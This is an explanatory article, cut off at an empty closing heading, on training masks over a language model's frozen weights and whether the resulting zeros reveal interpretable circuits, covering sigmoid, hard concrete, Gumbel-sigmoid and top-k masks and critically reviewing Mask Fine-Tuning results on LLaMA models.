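# Whether learned masks over a language model's weights reveal interpretable connections

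## What a mask over weights is and what it would have to show

A mask is an array of numbers that multiplies part of a neural network. A 1 in the mask keeps the network's original value, and a 0 removes it. Researchers train masks over language models, the networks behind chatbots, to adapt a model to a new task, to shrink it, or to find out which of its connections produce a particular behaviour. Anyone who reads a trained mask as a map of the model assumes that the pattern of ones and zeros corresponds to something inside the model. Whether that is true depends on what the mask selected and on the results of further checks.

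### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores by arithmetic on lists of numbers, and the weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. They are arranged in grids called matrices. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly input j affects output i, which is why people also call a weight a connection. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has about eight billion weights.

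Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part has several heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to a running list of numbers for the token. The MLP works on each token separately. Each MLP neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, passes the sum through a simple function (often one that turns negative sums into zero) and sends the result on through another set of weights.

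Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the model's error, or "loss", on example text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, whereas mask training keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the mask.

### What the mask does to a matrix

Take a weight matrix $W$ and a mask $M$ of the same shape. The model then runs with

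$$W' = W \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, use this formula for Mask Fine-Tuning (MFT), their way of adapting a model by training a mask over its frozen weights. With two inputs and two outputs it might look like this:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

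For the input (1, 1), $W$ gives the outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, while $W'$ gives 2 and 3.5. The mask has cut the connection from the second input to the first output and left the other three unchanged. Its sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, is 25%.

That was a hard mask, whose values are only 0 or 1. The part of the network that a hard mask keeps is called a subnetwork. A soft mask can also take values in between. With 0.4 in place of the 0, the cut connection keeps 40% of its strength and the first output becomes 1.6. Soft masks are harder to interpret. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose hard masks because they wanted to inspect the function the network had already learned, and rescaling the weights might change it. They masked single weights instead of whole neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron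 using different weights, so the neuron may do little more than relay signals for both. Other researchers mask larger units, called nodes, with one number per neuron or attention channel.

### Keeping a few weights, removing a few, changing a few

Papers in this area often report that a small subset of weights matters for a task. This claim can refer to three quite different operations, and the "sparse pattern" consists of something different in each.

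Masks that keep only a few weights come closest to what most people would expect. Csordás and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that pushes every weight towards removal, so that a weight should survive only if the target function needs it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do something similar with nodes, in models they trained to have few connections. One result is a circuit, a small set of connected parts that supposedly carries out one behaviour. It closes a quotation in Python code and has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The pattern here is a wiring diagram of the parts that carry out the behaviour while nearly everything else in the model is held at a constant value.

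A mask that removes only a few weights shows what training deleted, but it doesn't isolate a small circuit. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Zhang and colleagues coupled to an image encoder, their hard masks scored best at 0.05% sparsity, out of three levels. In a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, that means 500 zeros among a million entries, or one in every other row if spread evenly. The remaining 99.95% of the network still runs, and it contains whatever the model uses to handle grammar, recognize objects and answer questions. Zhang and colleagues write that their masks "reveal structured sparsity patterns". They may, but at this sparsity any such pattern describes only the deleted weights. Some deletions may also mean nothing, because the hard mask zeroes a fixed number of entries per matrix, whether or not that many weights interfered with the task.

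Deletions can still be informative. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-weight model. The model then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that get round its refusals, and kept most of its other abilities. They picked the weights with a score computed from gradients rather than by training a mask, but the same reasoning applies to trained masks. They conclude that the weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient for it, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. The zeros in this experiment mark weights that the behaviour needs, whereas those in Zhang and colleagues' Mask Fine-Tuning mark weights that the task can do without, or does better without.

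Fine-tuning sometimes changes only a small share of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for good answers, leaves most weights unchanged even when it could update all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a follow-up that retrained only the weights that had changed. In models of seven to eight billion parameters, over 99.9% of the weights ended up within 0.0001 of the values that full training had given them. Much of that agreement is expected, since both runs leave most weights at their starting values. The pattern shows which weights training changed, but the new behaviour may depend on any number of weights that stayed the same.

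### Why researchers want a readable map, and why weights resist reading

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe its most ambitious version as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. Weights are the obvious place to start because they stay the same whatever the input. There are also practical reasons to study them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) say that without an account of the parameters, it is hard to edit a model with predictable results or to predict how it will behave on data unlike the data one studied.

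The weights of ordinary models are hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the language of a text) than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can produce superposition in very small networks.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the network stores them as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

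$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The reading for red is the projection onto the red arrow. Pure red gives 1. Pure green and pure blue each give −½, which a neuron can remove by setting negative sums to zero. So the scheme works as long as only one colour is present. When red and green are both present, the reading for red drops to ½. A network can tolerate such errors if most features are absent from most inputs.

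The first of the two stored numbers is 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue, so any weight that takes this number as its input carries information about all three colours. Cutting that weight changes how the next layer handles all three at once. A mask over ordinary weights can only make cuts of this kind.

The same problem affects connections between features. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features share dimensions, the connections between them must share weights. A circuit that copies each colour unchanged should link red to green with strength 0. In the example above, the link has strength −½, a by-product of the colours sharing dimensions. Olah et al. call such by-products interference weights.

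Turner and colleagues have since found them in a small but real transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions and features. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Useful and harmful connections turned up at every strength, so one cannot read only the strongest ones and ignore the rest. Each connection is a product of several of the model's matrices, so deleting one does not correspond to any edit of the original weights, and a mask over those weights cannot remove the connections one by one.

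Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, then tested the rule on fresh text. The rules held up reliably for 0.4% of the sampled weights in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, and for 1.5% in a second ordinary model. In two models trained with most weights at zero, the shares were 15% and about 10%. The true shares may be higher, because the rules could only mention nearby tokens. However, a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight computes.

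### What would count as an explanation

Suppose someone trains a mask and claims that the small subnetwork it leaves is the circuit for some behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the three usual criteria for such a claim: the circuit matches the whole model's performance, contains nothing superfluous, and leaves out nothing that the model uses. A claim based on a learned mask needs to meet a few more criteria.

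First, the kept part must be sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that when run alone it should do the task about as well as the whole model. The whole model passes this test trivially, and a model missing 0.05% of its weights passes almost as trivially, so the test is informative only when the kept part is small. The test must also specify what replaces the removed parts. A removed weight is set to zero, but a removed node can be set to zero, its average value or its value on a similar input, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this choice matters a great deal.

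Removing the weights that the mask keeps, while leaving the rest of the model intact, should destroy the behaviour. The damage should also be specific to that behaviour, since breaking the whole model would destroy any behaviour. Orgad and colleagues checked this by zeroing a random set of weights of similar size, which did not reproduce their effect. If the behaviour survives the removal, the mask has left something out, possibly a backup route.

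These two demands are hard to meet. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned them into strict statistical tests, added a third for superfluous connections, and applied all three to six published circuits. The two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, although all four differed greatly from random subnetworks.

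A learned mask should be stable, meaning that training it again on the same model from a different random start should keep the same weights. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) observes that many circuits may match the whole model equally well, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique. Runs may disagree because of noise in the training, or because the model contains several routes that are each sufficient alone. In the second case, more runs will not produce a single answer. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a method with a consistent bias will also keep the same weights each time.

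The method should find nothing when applied to a model that lacks the behaviour. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis identified brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Mask training seems especially prone to this failure because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are weights. If it can find a mask that produces a behaviour in a network that never learned it, then finding one in a trained network is only weak evidence that the mask reveals connections the network learned.

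The parts must also work in the subnetwork as they do in the whole model. "Faithfulness" is more useful as a name for this stricter requirement than for a match in output alone, which is how many papers use it. Suppose one weight adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. A mask that removes both leaves the output unchanged, so both look irrelevant. But removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so both were contributing to it. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the output stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly unneeded parts is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

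Finally, a person has to be able to say what the surviving parts do. A list of 40,000 matrix coordinates might pass every other test and still leave a reader unable to do this. In the quotation circuit of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, one neuron responds to quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries that information forward to the point where the string has to close.

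## How gradient descent learns a mask

A hard mask assigns 0 or 1 to each weight, so N weights have 2^N possible masks, which is more than a million for only 20 weights. Gradient descent cannot search these masks directly because it relies on how the loss responds to slight changes in a number, and a hard mask's values cannot change slightly. Researchers therefore give each weight a score, a trainable number that can take any value, and compute the mask from the scores. Their methods differ mainly in how they turn scores into mask values and in whether training penalizes keeping a weight. Both choices affect what one can conclude from a 0 or a 1 in the finished mask.

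### The sigmoid mask and its gradient

S-MFT, the soft-mask version of Mask Fine-Tuning by Zhang and colleagues, uses the simplest construction:

$$M=\sigma\!\left(\frac{S}{T}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns large positive scores into values near 1, large negative scores into values near 0, and a score of 0 into 0.5. The fixed temperature T sets how gradual the transition from 0 to 1 is. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, every score starts at 7 and T is 2.3, so every mask value starts at about 0.95 and the masked model starts out close to the original.

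Take a single weight w with score s and mask value m, so that the effective weight is w′ = wm. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the effective weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as w′ increases. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the score:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w'}\cdot\frac{\partial w'}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}=g\cdot w\cdot\frac{m(1-m)}{T}.$$

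The score's gradient is the loss gradient with respect to the effective weight, times the original weight, times the slope of the sigmoid. Each training step multiplies this gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the score.

We can work through one such step with the small matrix from the previous section. Its first output is the sum of two inputs weighted by 2 and −1, so the input (1, 1) gives 1. Suppose the correct output for the new task is 2 and the loss is half the squared error. For simplicity, only the weight −1 has a mask, with a score of 2 and T = 1.

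- The mask value is σ(2) = 0.881, so the output is 2 − 0.881 = 1.119 and the error is −0.881.
- The input is 1, so the loss gradient at the effective weight is also −0.881.
- Multiplying by the original weight, −1, gives +0.881.
- The slope of the sigmoid is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, which makes the score's gradient 0.0925.

With a learning rate of 10 (much larger than usual, to make the change visible), the score falls from 2 to 1.075 and the mask value from 0.881 to 0.746. The output rises to 1.254 and the loss drops from 0.388 to 0.278. Repeating the step would weaken the connection further, which is correct because removing it gives the best output.

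### Why gradient times weight matters

The product gw also has a meaning outside mask training. Removing a weight changes it by −w, and if the loss kept the same slope all the way to zero, the loss would change by −gw:

$$\mathcal L(0)\approx\mathcal L(w)-g\,w.$$

When gw is positive, removing the weight should therefore lower the loss, and this is exactly when gradient descent lowers the score. In the example, the unmasked model has g = −1 and w = −1, so the estimated decrease in loss is 1. Removing the weight actually lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The estimate has the right sign but is twice the actual decrease, because the slope flattens as the weight is removed.

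*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for shrinking networks, describes a related score, the absolute value of gw. This score measures how sensitive the loss is to a weight, but not whether the weight raises or lowers the loss. Mask training keeps the sign and recomputes the estimate at every step, after the other mask values have changed, so it can pick up some interactions between weights that a single calculation on the original model would miss. Within any one step, though, it estimates the effect of removing two weights by adding their separate effects, which is wrong if one can compensate for the other's removal.

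### The flat ends of the sigmoid

The sigmoid is steepest at a score of 0, where its slope is 1/(4T), and nearly flat at both ends. In the worked example, a starting score of 6 instead of 2 would have given a mask value of 0.9975. The slightly larger error would have given slightly more reason to weaken the connection, but the score's gradient would have been about 38 times smaller because the sigmoid is much flatter at 6.

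Once a score has moved far in either direction, the curve that converts it to a mask value is nearly flat, so examples that would push the score back barely change it. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage because it consolidates choices that training has already made. But their masks start near 1, where the curve is already flat, so the same damping applies before training has made any choice. Their starting scores and temperatures imply an initial slope of about 0.033 for Gemma-2B and 0.00025 for Phi-2, a factor of about 130. A mask value still near 1 at the end of training may therefore belong to a weight that the task needs, or to one whose score hardly moved.

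The optimizer can reduce the problem. Adam, a common version of gradient descent, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, and Csordás and colleagues note that this can offset the scaling that a temperature introduces. Small, steady gradients can then still move a score a long way, but if the gradients are mostly noise, Adam amplifies the noise too.

Mask values in S-MFT also tend to stay near 1 because its loss contains only the prediction error, with no penalty pushing them towards zero. If a weight makes no difference to the task, g is close to 0 and the weight's score stays roughly where it started. A low value in such a mask is evidence that weakening the weight reduced the training loss at some point, but a high value is only weak evidence that the task needs the weight.

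### The hard concrete distribution

A sigmoid also never reaches exactly 0, so a sigmoid mask weakens connections without removing any. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) wanted both exact zeros and a penalty for every weight kept. They penalised the number of non-zero weights, known as the L0 norm. This penalty is the same for a large weight as for a small one, so it favours removing weights but not shrinking them. However, the count changes in whole-number steps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

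Their solution is to make the mask random. Every training step draws a new mask, and the score sets how likely each value is. A small change in a score then changes the average loss smoothly, even though single masks may contain exact zeros. For a weight with score s, the draw goes as follows:

$$u\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),\qquad v=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u}+s}{\beta}\right),$$

$$m=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ (\zeta-\gamma)\,v+\gamma)\bigr).$$

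The first line adds random noise to the score and passes the result through a sigmoid with temperature β. The second line stretches the range from (0, 1) to (γ, ζ), then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Louizos and colleagues set γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the stretching gives exact zeros and ones a nonzero probability. The resulting distribution is called "hard concrete".

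With a score of 0 and u = 0.3, v is 0.219, which stretches to 0.163, so the connection has 16% of its full strength in that step. With u = 0.1, v is 0.036, which stretches to −0.057, and the cut-off changes that to exactly 0.

The penalty is the expected number of non-zero mask values, which has a simple formula:

$$\lambda\sum_i P(m_i\neq 0)=\lambda\sum_i\sigma\!\left(s_i-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

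At a score of 0, a weight has an 83% chance of a non-zero mask value. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the prediction loss. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, applied this construction to the frozen weights of BERT, an older language model, and divided the penalty by the number of weights. They kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, which let the mask adapt to the task before the penalty applied. They then raised λ steadily over the next half and held it fixed for the last quarter.

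The penalty gives every score a gradient at every step, while the prediction loss does so only when the sampled mask value falls strictly between 0 and 1. The cut-off sets all other draws to exactly 0 or 1, where a small change in the score doesn't change the mask value. At a score of −3, fewer than one draw in five falls strictly between 0 and 1, so the task only occasionally provides a gradient that could restore the weight.

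In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) set a limit on how many units the mask may select, instead of fixing λ. Training adjusts λ along with the scores, so the penalty gets stronger while the mask is over the limit. Their masks reverse the usual convention, so a 1 marks a neuron whose value they replace with a learned one, and a 0 leaves the neuron alone. They compared this method with REINFORCE, an older technique that draws hard masks and makes the successful ones more likely, without using the gradient through the mask. REINFORCE took at least seven times as long to converge.

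### Straight-through estimators

Another option is to run the model with a real hard mask and use a substitute gradient. A straight-through estimator treats the step from score to hard mask as if it were a smooth function when it computes gradients. Csordás and colleagues combine this with random draws in a construction called the Gumbel-sigmoid. For a score l, which they call a logit, they compute

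$$n=\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2},\qquad v=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l-n}{\tau}\right),\qquad b=\bigl[\mathbf 1_{v>0.5}-v\bigr]_{\text{stop}}+v,$$

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, n is the noise they produce, and the indicator is 1 if v is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The bracket marked "stop" counts as a constant in the gradient calculation. Numerically, the two copies of v cancel and b is exactly 0 or 1. For the gradient only the last v counts, and v changes smoothly with the score.

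The chance of keeping a weight turns out to be σ(l), whatever the temperature τ. The mask value is 1 when v > 0.5, which means that l is larger than n. Rearranging gives U₁ > U₂ raised to the power e^l. For a given U₂ that has probability 1 − U₂^(e^l), and averaging over U₂ gives

$$P(b=1)=1-\frac{1}{e^{l}+1}=\sigma(l).$$

Each score corresponds to a probability of keeping the weight. Csordás and colleagues start every weight at a probability of 0.9, which is a score of about 2.2. They usually draw four to eight masks per batch and apply them to different examples, because a gradient based on a single mask is noisy.

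Their penalty is α times the sum of the scores. Unlike with the hard concrete penalty, its gradient is α whatever the score, which matters late in training. The score of a weight that the task does not need keeps falling at the same rate, and a weight survives only if the prediction loss offsets the penalty. This comes closer to testing whether the task needs a weight than anything in S-MFT, although the result depends on α, as it does on λ for hard concrete masks. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used hard concrete masks with a penalty and still kept 50–70% of the weights in most layers.

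Straight-through estimators ignore the step, which biases the gradient, so Louizos and colleagues rejected them. Csordás and colleagues accept the error but point out that it cannot build up from layer to layer. The masks act directly on the weights, so any path a gradient takes back to a score crosses only one such step.

### Top-k selection

One can also do without random draws and simply rank the scores. H-MFT, the hard-mask version of Mask Fine-Tuning, removes a fixed share of each matrix, namely the entries whose scores have the smallest absolute values. In the gradient calculation Zhang and colleagues treat the mask as equal to the score, which leaves

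$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s}\approx\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial m}=g\,w.$$

The gradient no longer includes the sigmoid's slope, which is close to zero at both ends, so removed weights still receive gradients and can come back. No penalty is needed because the experimenter fixes the number of zeros in advance. But whether a weight is kept now depends on its rank within its matrix. If two equally useful weights are in different matrices, one can be kept and the other removed because more weights in its matrix rank above it.

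Ranking scores by absolute value also causes a problem. If removing a weight would help, each gradient descent step lowers its score. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 correctly brings the weight closer to removal, but if the score keeps falling to −0.5, its absolute value rises again and the weight may return. Scores that start well above zero and move little do not have this problem.

*Movement Pruning* (2020) avoids the problem by ranking the plain scores. It trains the weights along with the scores and can add a penalty, the sum of σ(S), that lowers the scores over time. *BERMo* (2021) writes the movement pruning score as minus the running total of gradient times weight. Ordinary fine-tuning would change a weight w with gradient g by a small multiple of −g, which shrinks the weight exactly when gw is positive. Low scores therefore go to weights that fine-tuning is moving towards zero, whatever their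 size, which is where the method gets its name. In mask training with frozen weights, the scores record much the same information, although the weights don't change.

### Sharpening the sigmoid during training

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, avoid both random draws and substitute gradients. Their mask is a sigmoid whose steepness b increases during training:

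$$m=\sigma(b\,s),\qquad b=b_{\text{final}}^{\,t},$$

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The loss includes λ times the sum of the mask values. They trained the weights along with the scores, but the construction is the same for frozen weights.

For example, if two weights have scores of 0.05 and −0.05 and the final steepness is 200, the value used for most experiments, their mask values start at 0.51 and 0.49. Halfway through training, the steepness b is about 14 and the values are 0.67 and 0.33. At the end they are 0.99995 and 0.00005. The soft mask is then practically hard, so the final step, which sets the mask to 1 for positive scores and 0 for the rest, changes almost nothing.

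As the steepness increases, the scores eventually stop changing. For a score of 0.05, the slope of the mask is 0.25 at the start, rises to about 3.1 halfway through and falls to 0.009 by the end. Scores further from zero stop changing sooner. Savarese and colleagues warn that a higher final steepness makes the gradients vanish earlier, which stops mask training. When they repeat the procedure to remove more weights, they reset the steepness to 1 at the start of each round.

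They also found that varying the penalty's weight, λ, between 0 and 10⁻⁸ mostly left the sparsity unchanged, while the starting score strongly affected it. So even when the loss includes a penalty, the penalty may not have decided which weights survived.

| Method | Mask value during training | Penalty on kept weights | Final mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MFT (Zhang and colleagues) | Sigmoid, never exactly 0 or 1 | None | Soft |
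| H-MFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 or 1, by rank | None; number of zeros fixed | Hard |
| Movement pruning (*Movement Pruning*) | 0 or 1, by rank | Optional, on the sigmoid of the scores | Hard |
| Hard concrete (Louizos and colleagues) | Random, sometimes exactly 0 or 1 | Expected number of non-zero values | Some values may stay soft |
| Gumbel-sigmoid (Csordás and colleagues) | Random, 0 or 1 | Sum of the scores | Hard |
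| Continuous sparsification (Savarese and colleagues) | Sigmoid that steepens | Sum of the mask values | Hard |

### Whether a soft mask changes the function

Csordás and colleagues object that soft masks may change a model's function by rescaling its weights. For example, a neuron that subtracts its second input from its first and sets negative results to zero responds only if the first input is larger. A soft mask that halves the second weight makes it respond whenever the first input is more than half the second. For the inputs 0.6 and 1, the original neuron outputs 0 and the masked one outputs 0.1. The mask has changed the comparison without removing a connection. If the masked model does well on the task, the ability may have come from this adjustment.

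The sigmoid mask of Zhang and colleagues limits how training can change the model. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so every effective weight lies between zero and the original weight. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the mask cannot strengthen a connection, reverse its sign or create one where the weight was zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for changes of the same overall size, masks can therefore reach only a subset of the models that full fine-tuning can reach, so the mathematical bound on overfitting is at least as good for masks. This argument is about how well the model will do on new examples, and it does not show that the model still computes the same function.

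The reply seems limited for two reasons. First, shrinking one weight can have the same effect on when a neuron responds as doubling another. The neuron above, with weights 1 and −0.5, responds to exactly the same inputs as one with weights 2 and −1. Second, the combined effect of several weights can change sign even though no single weight does. If an input affects the output by +1 along one route and −1.5 along another, the total is −0.5. Reducing the second route to 40% of its strength changes the total to +0.4.

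A hard mask can also cause a reversal, since deleting the second route completely gives +1. But it rules out fine adjustment because each weight has two settings instead of a continuous range, which leaves less room to build a new function out of old parts. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer hard masks for inspection, but using one doesn't establish whether the function survived.

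### From a soft mask to a hard one

Turning a soft mask into a wiring diagram requires rounding each mask value to 0 or 1, which produces a different model. Suppose 100 connections each contribute 0.1 to a score, and each has a mask value of 0.4. Together they contribute 4, but rounding at 0.5 removes them all and the contribution drops to 0. If the mask values are 0.6 instead, rounding raises the total from 6 to 10. In both cases each connection's contribution changes by only 0.04, but the changes add up because they all go in the same direction.

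Zhang and colleagues give a bound on the damage. If the loss never changes faster than G per unit of change in the weights, replacing a mask M with a simpler version M̃ changes the loss by at most

$$G\,\lVert W\odot(M-\tilde M)\rVert_2,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The mask error counts in proportion to the size of the weight, so rounding 0.6 up to 1 matters a great deal for a large weight and hardly at all for a tiny one. Without a value for G, the bound cannot tell anyone whether a particular rounding is safe. One has to run the rounded model and measure.

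Random masks also have a gap, between the many masks drawn in training and the single mask used afterwards. Louizos and colleagues obtain the final mask by leaving out the noise, stretching σ(s) and cutting it off at 0 and 1. A weight with a score of −2.4 then gets exactly 0, even though it was present in about 31% of the training draws. Scores nearer zero give fractions, so the final mask may still be partly soft, and Kumon and Yanaka apply a threshold to make it hard. When Savarese and colleagues tested hard concrete masks on image classifiers with a noise-free final mask, accuracy was close to guessing at sparsities above 90%. Drawing several masks and keeping the best one worked far better, which suggests that much of the loss of accuracy came from switching to the noise-free mask.

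Csordás and colleagues keep a weight if its probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities were close to 0 or 1 after training, so applying the threshold changed little. But in early experiments on a task that turns written commands into actions, the threshold removed an entire layer of connections from the input. The word representations were larger than the task needed, so many different sets of connections could do the same job, and each set had a low chance of appearing in a draw. They solved this by making the representations smaller.

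For example, a task might need any one of ten interchangeable connections, each with a 30% chance of being present in a given draw of the mask. At least one is present in 97% of draws, so the model nearly always works during training. The threshold then removes all ten. Someone who took the zeros in the final mask to mark unneeded connections would wrongly conclude that the task needs none of the ten.

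Training with a hard mask from the start, as H-MFT does, avoids rounding. The two versions of Mask Fine-Tuning therefore produce separate masks. Zhang and colleagues use the soft mask only as a guide to how many weights the hard mask should remove, then train the hard mask's own scores. The weights it removes are not necessarily those with the lowest values in the soft mask.

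## Fine-tuning with masks: mask values, sparsity and performance

There are two claims about Mask Fine-Tuning: that a trained mask improves a language model, and that the mask's zeros reveal a pattern in the model's connections. Researchers tested the method in two sets of experiments. In one, they trained hard masks on text models that were already fine-tuned. In the other, they trained soft masks on models that answer questions about pictures, then used the soft mask's values to decide how many weights a hard mask should remove. The performance gains are mostly small but fairly consistent. The evidence for a pattern in the connections is much weaker, mainly because the number of low mask values depends on settings the researchers chose.

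### Removing weights from fine-tuned LLaMA models

In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned all the weights of two open models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B. They kept the version that performed best, which for LLaMA2-7B came after two to three passes through the data. They then froze that version and trained a hard mask over it for up to two more passes. They trained each mask for one domain (mathematics, coding or following instructions). Some masks started from a model fine-tuned on that domain alone, and others from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of all three.

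The masks covered only four consecutive layers. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues trained trial masks on 10% of the data and compared scores. Groups of four layers did better than groups of eight, and groups of sixteen did much worse. In LLaMA2-7B they chose layers 4–7 for mathematics, 20–23 for coding and 0–3 for instructions. In LLaMA3.1-8B they chose layers 24–27 for both mathematics and instructions, and 20–23 for coding.

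The mask removed 10% of the weights in those four layers. Zhang and colleagues report this as 2.7–3% of the whole model, which seems too high. Both models have 32 layers, so four layers hold at most an eighth of the weights, and 10% of that is 1.25%.

The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on a single domain. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and IF-Eval of instructions that a program can check. The random mask selects weights to remove at random, and the L1 mask selects them by absolute size, so neither involves training.

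| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | Continued fine-tuning | Random mask | L1 mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 46.9 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 47.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HumanEval | 29.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, IF-Eval | 41.4 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, GSM8K | 77.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, HumanEval | 51.2 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
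| LLaMA3.1-8B, IF-Eval | 59.8 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 65.8 |

The learned mask beat full fine-tuning in all 24 comparisons, including the other tests and the models fine-tuned on mixed data. In coding, the average gain was 1.95 points for LLaMA2-7B and 1.88 for LLaMA3.1-8B.

Most of these gains are small in absolute terms. Each HumanEval gain in the table amounts to four more problems solved out of 164. On mixed data, LLaMA2-7B improved by only 0.1 points on both mathematics tests. The scores also come from the best checkpoint (saved version) from mask training, and picking the best of several checkpoints would produce some small gains even if the mask had no effect. This selection is less likely to explain the six-point gain on IF-Eval.

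Longer training does not explain the gains. Continuing ordinary fine-tuning past the best version lowered the score in 22 of the 24 comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Yet mask training fitted the training data even more closely. In LLaMA2-7B, the training loss fell from 0.098 to 0.054 for coding and from 0.125 to 0.060 for instructions. So choosing which tenth of the weights to delete in four layers gives training a lot of freedom to fit examples.

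### What the random and L1 masks show

Both untrained masks usually lowered performance, so it matters which weights the mask removes. But the drop was often small. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the L1 mask lowered the GSM8K score by 1.9 points and did not lower the IF-Eval score. An earlier version of the paper reported much worse scores for the L1 mask, such as 15.5 instead of 28.9 on HumanEval with LLaMA2-7B, which made the learned mask's advantage look far larger.

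If removing an arbitrary tenth of the weights in the chosen layers lowers these models' scores by only a few points, many of the zeros in the learned mask may be there only to fill the 10% quota. A small fraction of the zeros could account for the whole gain, and the mask doesn't show which ones.

The evidence that the masks are specific to their domain is stronger. Zhang and colleagues also tested each single-domain model on the other two domains, with and without its mask. Applying the mask lowered 16 of the 24 scores, raised seven and left one unchanged. The largest drop was on HumanEval, from 50.0 to 44.5, with LLaMA3.1-8B's instruction mask. These results fit ordinary specialisation better than the removal of generally harmful weights, which should have helped more widely. In specialisation, training on one domain improves performance on that domain and somewhat reduces it on the others.

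### How much to remove from the LLaMA models

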